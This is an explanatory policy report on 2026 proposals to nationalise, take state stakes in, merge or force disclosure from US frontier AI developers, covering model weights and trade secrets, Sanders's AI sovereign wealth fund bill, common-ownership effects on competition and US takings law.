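# Seizing or nationalising frontier AI intellectual property: effects on competition, centralisation and the risk from self-improving AI

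## What a frontier AI company owns and what taking it could mean

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, can train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best existing capability. In the United States these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Politicians and writers have proposed that the state buy or seize these companies, take a share in them, direct them, merge them into one public project, or make them share what they know. Strictly, nationalisation means only transferring a company or its assets into state ownership. The looser measures belong in the same discussion because they target the same thing, which is mostly knowledge.

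Some advocates of a state takeover want the public to share in the profits. Others want to make AI safer, though opinion is divided on whether a takeover would do so. Companies that race each other may cut corners. A single project may be more careful, or it may put a dangerous technology in fewer hands with nobody to check them. The relevant risk depends on what the state takes, because some forms of taking leave only one developer and others could create more developers than exist now.

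### What the company owns

A frontier AI company's most valuable asset is the file containing its model weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a finished model in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* as "a large file on a computer". Making the file takes months of engineering, large curated datasets and an enormous computing bill, but it can be copied onto a disk. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft while they serve customers, notes that a competitor with a copy could reuse it, adapt it or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost. That is true of copying the file, but running a large model for millions of people still requires compute, the capacity of specialised chips in data centres,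 which cannot be copied.

The company also owns the code that runs the training and the data that goes into it. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) listed models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware among the intellectual property that Chinese rivals might acquire. Code and data are files, so they are as easy to copy as weights. But a copied dataset goes out of date, because customers' use of a model keeps producing corrections, preferences and odd cases, which the developer uses to build the next model. A state that copied the data without keeping the customers would not get this new data.

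Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and know-how that let a developer get more capability from the same chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, sorts them by stage: designs and data strategies for the main training run; techniques for improving a model afterwards, such as training it on people's judgements of its answers; and methods that make the finished model cheaper to run or better in use. The study also reports that the compute required for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years behind needs about eight times as much compute for the same result. Not all of that gain came from secrets, since developers published much of their work in those years. *AI Governance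 to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, observes that developers increasingly keep such insights unpublished for commercial reasons, and rates their security as probably more neglected than that of weights.

A secret of this kind can be in code, a document, a chat channel and three people's heads at once. Some secrets run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

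A frontier AI company also relies on knowledge that its staff have never written down, some of which they could not write down. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer. It describes an industry with no recipe to follow, where much depends on luck, judgement under time pressure, and a few specialists who are hard to replace. Because California lacks non-compete agreements, these specialists can leave for a rival at will. The essay's strongest evidence is Meta, which hired leading researchers on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still did not regain a place among the top US laboratories. This shows that money and famous names are not enough, though it doesn't show what was missing. A state cannot copy this knowledge, so it has to hire the people who have it or persuade them to stay.

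Patents and copyrights matter little for AI. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, so it covers human-written code but not weights, which a mathematical process produces. A patent requires an invention specific enough to define in an application, which rules out abstract ideas such as a description of a new algorithm. That leaves trade secrecy, for which *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the test in US law: the information must not be generally known, it must have economic value because others do not know it, and the owner must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret.

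A government can let others use a patented machine by issuing a compulsory licence, an order that permits use without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. Those users can learn how the machine works from the patent. A secret training method has no patent to learn from, so someone at the company has to hand the method over and, often, explain it.

It also changes what the government may owe. In US constitutional law, a taking is a government seizure of private property, for which the owner is due just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property for this purpose. Musser reads the later cases as leaving it unclear whether patents do. Trade secrets therefore have a firmer constitutional footing than patents, even though their protection ends as soon as the public learns the secret.

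### Why it is not a steel mill

Frontier developers resemble heavy industry in some respects. They control land, buildings, power capacity and vast numbers of chips, and they turn raw material into something the rest of the economy uses. But if the state seizes a steel mill, it gains what the owner loses, and the country has as many mills as before.

The state has more options when it takes knowledge. It can transfer the knowledge by taking the files and making the company delete its copies, although it can't delete what the engineers remember. It can copy the files and leave the company in business, so that both have them. It can publish the files, which is irreversible and ends the owner's rights in any trade secrets they contain. Or it can classify a method or forbid its use, which works until somebody else has the same idea.

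A mill also keeps making steel for decades, while a model soon becomes outdated. In jhallard's scenario, a model that the government extracts from an unwilling company falls behind the best commercial ones within a quarter. This makes it important to distinguish weights from methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do. Weights give their holder a working model at once, while methods let a holder with compute, data and skilled engineers build one generation of models after another. A government that wants to stay at the frontier would need the methods and those resources, which are harder to obtain than the weights.

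It is uncertain how long staff will remain the main practical obstacle to taking over a frontier AI company. jhallard contrasts a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, who can quit, with one in which 15 executives oversee increasingly automated research. The automated company is much like a defence contractor, which governments have decades of experience dealing with. Every frontier developer is trying to automate its research, so this obstacle may shrink as the models become more valuable.

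### Five forms of taking

The proposals come in five forms. The table sets out where each would leave the knowledge.

| Form | What the state gets | Who holds the knowledge afterwards | How many organisations can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share in the company | Stock, with dividends and perhaps votes | The company | As many as before |
| The whole company | The company and everything in it, except staff who leave | The company, now under state ownership | As many as before, if the state keeps it running and separate; departing staff may carry some knowledge to rivals |
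| Direction without ownership | Power over important decisions, sometimes access to models | The company, and any agency that obtains a copy | As many as before, plus those agencies; fewer if orders stop some developers' work |
| Merger into one public project | The weights, secrets, compute and staff of several companies | The project | One |
| Forced sharing | Possibly nothing for itself | The company and every recipient | From a few licensees to anyone with enough compute |

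Centralisation means a fall in the number of independent organisations that develop frontier AI, at the extreme to one. It does not depend on how wealthy the companies are or who their shareholders are. If the state buys half of each of the four American developers, there are still four, although having a common owner may make them less eager to compete. If the state takes over one and runs it well, there are still four, but if that company's researchers resign and it falls behind, there are three. If all four merge, there is one.

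Forced sharing would increase the number of frontier developers, but by how much depends on what companies must share. Recipients of weights can run and adapt an existing model, but weights alone don't enable them to train the next one. For that they would need the methods, along with chips and engineers that few have. An order to publish weights would therefore create many users but few new developers. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a milder requirement that large developers release small "analog" models, scaled-down relatives of their best ones, so that outsiders can work on safety without receiving the full system. That would spread understanding but probably add no competitor at the frontier.

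### When AI does the research

The number of developers matters more if AI comes to do AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Something similar but weaker already exists, which jhallard calls the intelligence flywheel. A better coding model makes a developer's programmers faster, so they release the next model sooner.

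In full recursive self-improvement, models would improve themselves without human intervention. If the process accelerated, it would lead to an intelligence explosion, with very large gains in a short time. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. It also concedes that takeoff has no clear definition, which is a problem for any government that plans to intervene at that point.

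How a government takes over frontier AI determines how many organisations use AI to improve AI, and with how much compute. A merger would give one project the chips of several companies, while forced sharing would give the methods to many organisations, most of them with far fewer chips. Ordinarily, a follower that obtains the leader's methods can hope to catch up. But once each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a lead of a few months might widen instead.

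### From AI nationalism to the proposals of 2026

Predictions that states would try to take control of AI companies predate the current generation of models. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth argued that progress in machine learning would set off an arms race between countries, with governments protecting national champions, blocking foreign takeovers and competing for talent. He listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from most to least common at the time. Funding research came first and nationalising domestic AI companies came last, but he expected governments to make much more use of the measures at the bottom of the list.

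Hogarth's test case was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it might still buy the company out. The question was worth asking because, by his estimate, perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to leading research, and DeepMind had the densest concentration of them. Hogarth did not welcome the race he foresaw, which he thought might speed up AI development. He hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good under a non-profit international organisation.

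In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would gather frontier AI research into a single project on the model of the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke, also writing in 2024, thought this unlikely because the field had more than a trillion dollars of private funding, tens of thousands of participants and parent companies too large to buy, and because the government could get what it needed more easily in other ways. They expected soft nationalisation, which is state control over a company's important decisions without state ownership. The government would introduce this control gradually, through inspections, board seats, security rules and limits on customers or training runs, and would take ownership only as a last resort.

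The idea that a state can control frontier AI without owning it has held up well. The obstacles that Cheng and Katzke saw to full nationalisation are more doubtful. Critics replied that legal and financial difficulties would matter little to a government that seriously feared superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. No government has yet been that afraid, so the question remains unsettled.

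Nationalising frontier AI became an ordinary political question in 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The Cairo Review described nationalisation as a continuum, from state access to models, through authority over their release, to formal seizure. It judged that the United States was not close to seizure, but that soft nationalisation was already under way.

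Calls for public ownership of AI companies have multiplied. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50 per cent public ownership of those with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026), and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued for going further. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argued for nationalising the two companies if they fail to win over investors. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

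These complaints call for different remedies. A public fund addresses concerns about wealth but lets every company keep its weights, so it would do little to satisfy someone who believes the weights are a weapon. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both government control and government ownership. He says every major technological revolution has brought demands for central management, always on the grounds that the technology is too powerful to go without it.

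## Taking a share of the companies

A state that acquires shares in a company usually gains a claim on part of the profits and a vote on who runs the business, while the weights and algorithmic secrets stay with the company. The most ambitious American proposal of this kind is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would put half of every large AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

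Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its text is still worth reading closely because it specifies details that the vaguer proposals leave open.

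### Which companies would pay

The tax would fall on any corporation or partnership whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. AI business covers data centres, computing infrastructure such as chips and networking equipment, advanced robotics, and "AI services". "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 calculations to train. The Treasury would adjust that threshold each year as training methods improve.

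The test counts gross receipts, so a company that loses money still qualifies, as Reason (2026) pointed out. The threshold is also low for a frontier developer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $47 billion in May, more than 200 times the threshold. The tax would also apply to many companies other than frontier developers, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) put the sheer number of companies first among the bill's practical problems.

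Under a threshold like this, a robotics firm whose receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from keeping all its shares to owing half of them. It could not avoid this by splitting in two, because the bill counts companies under common control as one. Moving its headquarters abroad would rarely help if its managers stayed in the United States.

### How 100 shares become 200

The company would have to meet the tax by issuing new shares, rather than handing over existing ones, until the Treasury held half of the total. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which must issue another 100 to the Treasury. The stake of an investor with 20 of the original shares would fall from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. The company gains no cash, chips or customers in exchange, so the investor's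 holding would also lose half its value unless the market revalued the whole company. Opponents could argue in court that such a tax is really a taking.

Sanders calls the tax "one-time", but the bill also requires the company to match every later issue of shares with an equal issue to the Treasury. This makes it expensive to raise money by selling shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, with the state and the private shareholders holding $50 billion each. It sells $10 billion of new shares to an outside investor and becomes worth $110 billion. The state's half rises to $55 billion, though the state has invested nothing. The new investor has $10 billion, and the earlier private shareholders are left with $45 billion. They have lost 50 cents for every dollar raised, and they break even only if the company turns each new dollar into two dollars of value. Companies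 would therefore rely more on borrowing and reinvested profits, which don't require a matching issue to the Treasury.

The matching rule also covers staff pay. When an engineer's stock award vests, the Treasury receives as many shares as the engineer does, even if the company promised the award before the law existed. That would make it more expensive for frontier developers to keep their specialists by paying them in stock.

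### Who would vote the state's shares

A new body within the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the lists as bipartisan, but the bill's text requires lists only from those two leaders, who may belong to the same party. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

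Appointees could not own shares in any company subject to the tax, or have worked for one in the two years before their appointment. One seat is for someone with experience developing, deploying or governing AI. Because the tax covers so much of the industry, the employment rule would exclude most people who have recently trained a frontier model.

With half the votes, the commission could block decisions, but it could impose its own only if some private shareholders sided with it or did not vote. Where private shareholders are many and scattered, some never vote, so the commission would win almost every contest. Founders could not protect themselves with special shares that carry extra votes, because the state would receive half of every class, leaving a founder who had 60 per cent of the votes with 30 per cent.

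The commission would also elect as many directors as its shares allowed. The commission and these directors would have a duty to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not profit. In an ordinary company, shareholders can sue directors who sacrifice the company's interests to some other cause. The U.S. Senate text protects the state's directors from such suits even where their goals conflict with the company's financial interests. A state director could therefore vote to hold back a dangerous model at great cost to the shareholders and face no personal liability.

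### Splitting AI from everything else

A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. The AI company could then not own, lend to or share directors with any other kind of business, and no firm in another line of business could hold it. Google would have to part with Google DeepMind. The bill does not specify how large a stake counts as holding a company so, read literally, it might also force technology firms to give up their minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

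Separation gives the public a share of the AI business without a share of, for instance, a search engine. It leaves the number of frontier developers unchanged, at least at first, but cuts some of them off from a wealthy parent company. Google DeepMind can now draw on Google's advertising income. As a separate company, it would have to raise money from outside, and the matching rule makes issuing new shares costly.

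### What the fund would pay

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, which implies that the companies together are worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic might each go public at about $1 trillion, so much of the fund would have to consist of stakes in chipmakers, data centres and the AI arms of large technology companies.

Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

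The fund would have difficulty raising cash for the payout, because it would consist of shares and the payout would depend on their price, even if the companies paid no dividends. Half of any dividends would go to private shareholders, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion to supply $350 billion from dividends alone, and OpenAI is still losing money. The commission could sell shares instead, which the bill neither requires nor forbids, but each sale would reduce the state's votes, and the matching rule would not bring its share back to half.

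Sanders also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if valuations fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but if their price halved, the payment would halve too, and Congress would have to cut any programmes that relied on it or fund them another way.

### Smaller stakes

President Trump told reporters on 5 June 2026 that the government might take stakes in the leading AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts Trump's voluntary stakes with Sanders's compulsory tax. Lichtenberg reports that the libertarian Cato Institute estimates the Trump administration already holds stakes in about 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalising AI would speed up the fusion of corporate and government power.

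Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had privately suggested a government stake to officials before Sanders published his plan. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies, but could not support 50 per cent. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent. OpenAI proposed that its American rivals do the same, according to GMA Network's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*. The Next Web (2026) explained that the companies would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, so the government would pay nothing.

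Lichtenberg objects that buying government stakes in companies that lose billions amounts to a bailout. This is a reasonable objection to buying shares, but it hardly applies if the shares are donated.

A 5 per cent stake would have much smaller effects than a 50 per cent stake. A company with 100 shares could create it by issuing slightly more than five new ones, which would reduce a 20 per cent holder to 19 per cent. Five per cent of the same $14 trillion in companies would make a fund of $700 billion, which would pay about $100 per person at Sanders's rate. The fund's shares would seldom decide the outcome of a shareholder vote.

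No company is known to have accepted even this. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. Anthropic has suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", and the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes that phrase in support of the bill. But a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake in the company (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). On 7 October, the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

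### One owner in four rival companies

These plans could reduce competition even though none of them reduces the number of developers. A shareholder with equal stakes in two rivals gains nothing when one takes customers from the other. Economists call such overlapping stakes common ownership, and they have a way to measure it.

The Herfindahl index is the standard measure of how concentrated a market is. It is calculated by squaring each company's market share in per cent and adding up the squares. Four companies with 25 per cent each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, while a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000.

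The version for common ownership adds a term for each company's interest in its rivals' profits. It assumes that managers serve their shareholders in proportion to the shares each one holds, in other words that control is proportional to ownership. From this comes a weight, *w*, for how much the managers of company A value a dollar of company B's profit compared with a dollar of their own:

*w* = (sum over all shareholders of their share of A × their share of B) ÷ (sum over all shareholders of their share of A, squared)

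The modified index adds one term to the ordinary index for every pair of different companies: A's market share × B's market share × *w*. Each pair counts twice, once in each direction, so four companies produce twelve terms. If each company has 25% of the market, each term is 625 × *w*, and the modified index is 2,500 + 7,500 × *w*.

Suppose the state holds half of each company and thousands of small investors hold the other half. The state adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The small investors add practically nothing, because the square of a tiny share is negligible. So *w* is 1 and the index is 10,000, the same as for a monopoly. Now suppose instead that a different founder holds the other half of each company. Each founder cares about only one company, so adds 0.25 to the bottom and nothing to the top. Then *w* is one half and the index is 6,250.

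| Who owns each of the four companies | *w* | Modified index |
|---|---|---|
| No owner in common | 0 | 2,500 |
| State 5%, separate founder 19%, the rest scattered | 0.06 | 2,986 |
| State 50%, separate founder 50% | 0.50 | 6,250 |
| State 50%, separate founder 10%, the rest scattered | 0.96 | 9,712 |
| State 50%, the rest scattered | 1 | 10,000 |

The founders with 19 and 10 per cent each held 20 per cent before the state's new shares diluted them. Dilution therefore affects competition both by giving the companies a common owner and by reducing the stakes of the people whose fortunes depend on a single company.

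These figures are illustrative, and the formula can mislead. If the state held only 5 per cent of each company and all the other shares were scattered among many small holders, *w* would again be 1 and the index 10,000, although nobody would expect a 5 per cent holder to run four companies as a monopoly. The formula also assumes that shareholders want profit, so the index measures the incentive to compete less that common ownership creates for owners who care about returns. Sanders's commission would have a legal duty to promote fair competition, and might vote for lower prices where a private owner of the same shares would not.

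Sanders's bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every state director has the same goals. It cites section 8 of the Clayton Act, which forbids one person to serve as a director of two competing firms, and describes common ownership as "generally illegal under federal law". That overstates the law, since section 8 concerns directors, and ordinary investment funds often own shares in rival companies. But the doubt about enforcement is sound. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so outsiders could compare them across companies, but identical votes could reflect either collusion or the same sincere view of public safety. Separate trustees for each company's shares would be a stronger safeguard, but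 the bill doesn't provide for them.

### Does the public have a claim to half?

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the wealth partly belongs to everyone. He compares it to oil money, which Norway and Alaska put into public funds. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend for decades.

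The argument fits a developer that trained its models on other people's writing, but it hardly fits a maker of networking equipment or industrial robots, which the bill taxes at the same rate. The remedy also doesn't match the complaint, since an author whose novel went into a training set would receive the same payment as somebody who has never written anything, and foreign authors would receive nothing. Sanders could answer that equal payments are the best available approximation because nobody can trace a model's value back to millions of contributors. That answer supports a public share in the profits, but it doesn't establish that the share should be half or that it should come with votes.

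Sanders makes a separate argument for the votes, which is that fewer than a dozen people now make decisions that will affect everyone's work, privacy and safety, with no democratic input. The American Action Forum replies that politics would corrupt the companies. It expects that suppliers would court the White House instead of improving their products, private directors would defer to the state's directors for fear of retribution, and the companies would use their government connections to win contracts and keep newcomers out.

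Part of this objection applies better to Trump's approach than to Sanders's. A president who negotiates stakes one company at a time can choose favourites, whereas a tax on every company above a threshold doesn't allow this. The point about newcomers is harder to answer. The state would own half of each established company and nothing of a start-up with $50 million in sales, so a rule that protected the established companies from the start-up would raise the value of the fund. The start-up would join the fund if it grew large enough, but a regulator can keep it from growing that large.

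### Slower development or larger payments

Sanders wants more than money from the fund. He says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", and he writes of a real fear that AI smarter than humans could act independently, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The bill would provide that ability at a single company. The commission could block a training run or a release, and its directors would be free to ignore the cost.

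Slowing the whole industry would be harder. If the commission held back only one company, customers would go to its rivals, and the frontier would advance almost as fast as before. To have much effect, the commission would have to vote for the same delay at every company, which looks very much like coordinating their competitive conduct, and the bill forbids that. The commission might argue that a common safety standard is not competitive conduct, but the bill defines neither term, and a company that wanted to go faster would take the question to court. The bill thus bans the most useful thing a common owner could do for safety. An owner with equal stakes in every developer loses little when they all slow down together, which is also why competition lawyers distrust such an owner.

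But the annual payout would give voters a reason to oppose safety delays. If a delay cut valuations by a fifth, the payout would fall by $70 billion, about $200 a person, and voters would notice soon because the formula averages prices over only a year. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government with such a stake would have reason to make sure the companies never fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic are attracted to the idea because it could protect them from regulation and competition. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company, but Congress could use other money or spare the companies a costly rule.

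Norway's fund has less of this problem because it invested oil money in thousands of companies around the world, which made the state less dependent on oil. Sanders's fund would hold shares in the taxed industry and would have to sell them to diversify. Until it did, the state would depend on that industry much as an oil state depends on oil.

The danger of dependence is easy to exaggerate, since the federal government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax and still regulates the companies that pay it. The commissioners would also be at some distance from the payments, because they would cast the votes while Congress distributed the money. In its first years, the commission might well slow individual companies, because its members would have been chosen for their caution and households would not yet be used to the payments. But once families were budgeting for $1,000 a year,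 a president would find it difficult to nominate anyone likely to reduce it.

A 5 per cent stake would create a smaller financial interest but give the government almost no power to restrain a company from within. The government can already restrain developers from outside. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, then lifted them. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observed that accepting the offer would give the government a vested interest when it weighed limits on an OpenAI release. If OpenAI were the only company to donate shares, the government would also profit from restricting OpenAI's rivals.

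## Taking over whole companies or merging them into one public project

Several writers want the state to take over entire companies rather than a share of them. They disagree about whether to pay the owners and whether the companies should then stay separate or merge into one project.

### Rescue or confiscation

Schneier would have the government wait for the companies to fail. In August 2026, he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that OpenAI and Anthropic may never make lasting profits, because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, the best models perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind. If investors abandoned the two companies, the state would take them over and split each in two. The model designers would work in something like a national laboratory, funded and overseen by Congress.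 The data centres would become utilities, like a public power or water company, with local or regional owners and regulated charges.

Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories, as the essay points out, but none has produced a model near the frontier. If free Chinese models make it impossible to sell Anthropic's at a profit, as the essay assumes, they would also draw customers away from a national laboratory. A public laboratory can survive without profits, but Congress would have to decide every year that its models were worth funding when others were free.

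The two writers also hope to replace competing training runs with scientific cooperation. If the two laboratories trained their models together, the United States would have three frontier developers instead of four, since Google DeepMind and xAI would remain in private hands.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) oppose taking shares in companies that are doing well. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they share Zuckerman's suspicion that the companies would give up stock in the hope of favourable policies. They prefer a tax on energy and AI that the public sector builds itself.

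*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for nationalising AI companies without delay and without paying their owners. Ackerman published it in November, after many readers took his October column calling for nationalisation as a proposal for a bailout. One reader had told him about the huge sums France paid to industry when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He sees AI as a weapon, so he treats its ownership as a question of sovereignty. He would take control of it using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards national defence.

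### One project instead of four companies

Both proposals start from the companies, while others start from the project that would replace them. In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would gather frontier research into one place by 2027 or 2028. He thought this might take the form of a joint venture that the companies entered more or less willingly, with a few hundred leading researchers moving into a secure facility. No such project exists yet, though the period his forecast covers has not ended. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which bases one of its scenarios on his account, lists how a national project would bring in the other developers as an unanswered question.

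The fullest answer comes from a Cambridge researcher. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper that appeared online in 2025, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies. It would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot and promise to buy the next generation of leading chips in advance, because other customers have already ordered the current one.
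2. The project builds a computing cluster, probably in the United States, and trains one frontier model under the protection of American security agencies. Member countries use the model over the internet, or licensed organisations in those countries receive the weights.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members buy the following generation of chips and train a larger model. They decide afresh each time, roughly every one or two years.
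4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the project first, and eventually perhaps only to the project. Private developers can join it, train smaller models of their own, or build on the models it produces.
5. The project negotiates with rivals such as China, and may open itself to inspections like those in nuclear arms treaties.

Belfield expects the fourth phase to cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Private companies would still be allowed to train frontier models, but they would not have the chips to do so. As the project moved on to new chips, it would sell its old ones to licensed organisations, so companies outside the project would always be about a generation behind.

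He models the arrangement on the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which one American company leads and allied countries pay for different levels of access. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. He still prefers a partnership to nationalisation, which he thinks would either cost trillions at market prices or, as outright expropriation, provoke fierce legal and political opposition. Nationalisation could also shake the stock market, because technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index and much of their value depends on AI.

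Belfield ranks an allied project above both private companies and a purely American project for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but below both for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and the one for misuse depends on the allies being able to restrain the American government, which he expects to make the decisions after consulting them. The allies' main leverage would be the threat to leave, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print advanced chips and a Taiwanese company makes the chips. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, so the threat would not be very convincing.

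### What American law requires

A president needs authority from Congress to seize a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Congress had earlier decided against allowing seizures in labour disputes. In the opinion that later courts have relied on most, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Truman gave back the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks. A president who seized a frontier AI developer by decree would face the same obstacle unless he could persuade a court that an existing statute allowed it.

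The government could take over an AI company much more easily if a statute authorised it. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property "for public use, without just compensation", but courts interpret public use very broadly. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private redevelopment because it was supposed to bring jobs and tax revenue. An AI company could hardly show that national security was a less public purpose. As long as the company can sue for compensation, it usually can't stop the taking, so the dispute would be over how much the government owes.

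Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a company could not charge more because its model had become a decisive weapon. The government also could not pay less by announcing a seizure and waiting for the shares to collapse, because courts disregard any fall in value that the coming seizure causes.

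This rule makes Schneier's plan cheap, since the shares of a failed company are worth little, though creditors would still have claims on its assets. One precedent is the insurer AIG, which the government rescued in 2008 with a loan, taking nearly 80 per cent of its stock in return. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a trial court found that the government had acted illegally but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed the claim over the stock, ruling that any such claim belonged to AIG, whose board had chosen not to sue.

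Ackerman's plan, by contrast, would seize the companies without paying for them. As long as they are worth more than a trillion dollars, that would require a constitutional amendment or a very different Supreme Court. *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) gives some support to a reply he might make, that governments don't owe compensation to the owner of a dangerous thing. In that case, the court upheld a ban on making alcohol that ruined a brewer, and Kansas owed him nothing. But Kansas closed the brewery rather than taking it over and running it. A government that banned a dangerous model, or ordered the company to delete it, could rely on *Mugler*, while one that wanted to keep the model and run it would probably have to pay.

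### Secrets and patents

A government that wanted only a company's knowledge would need to consider each kind of property separately. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* established that trade secrets are property, but Monsanto won only part of the case. It had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get permission to sell pesticides, and the agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and publish some of it. The court held that such use could be a taking for data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. From 1978 the statute warned companies how the agency would use their data, and Monsanto kept submitting it in exchange for permission to sell, so there was no taking for those years.

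That distinction could save the government a great deal of money. If it raided a developer today and copied its training methods, it would owe compensation. If Congress instead made disclosure of those methods a condition of a licence to release new models, the government might owe nothing for what developers disclosed afterwards. The Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisin growers. The Court accepted that a government can set such a condition on the sale of hazardous chemicals, but said "raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". A developer would therefore do better in court if its model seemed more like an ordinary product than a hazardous one, which would be awkward to argue for companies that have spent years warning about the dangers of AI.

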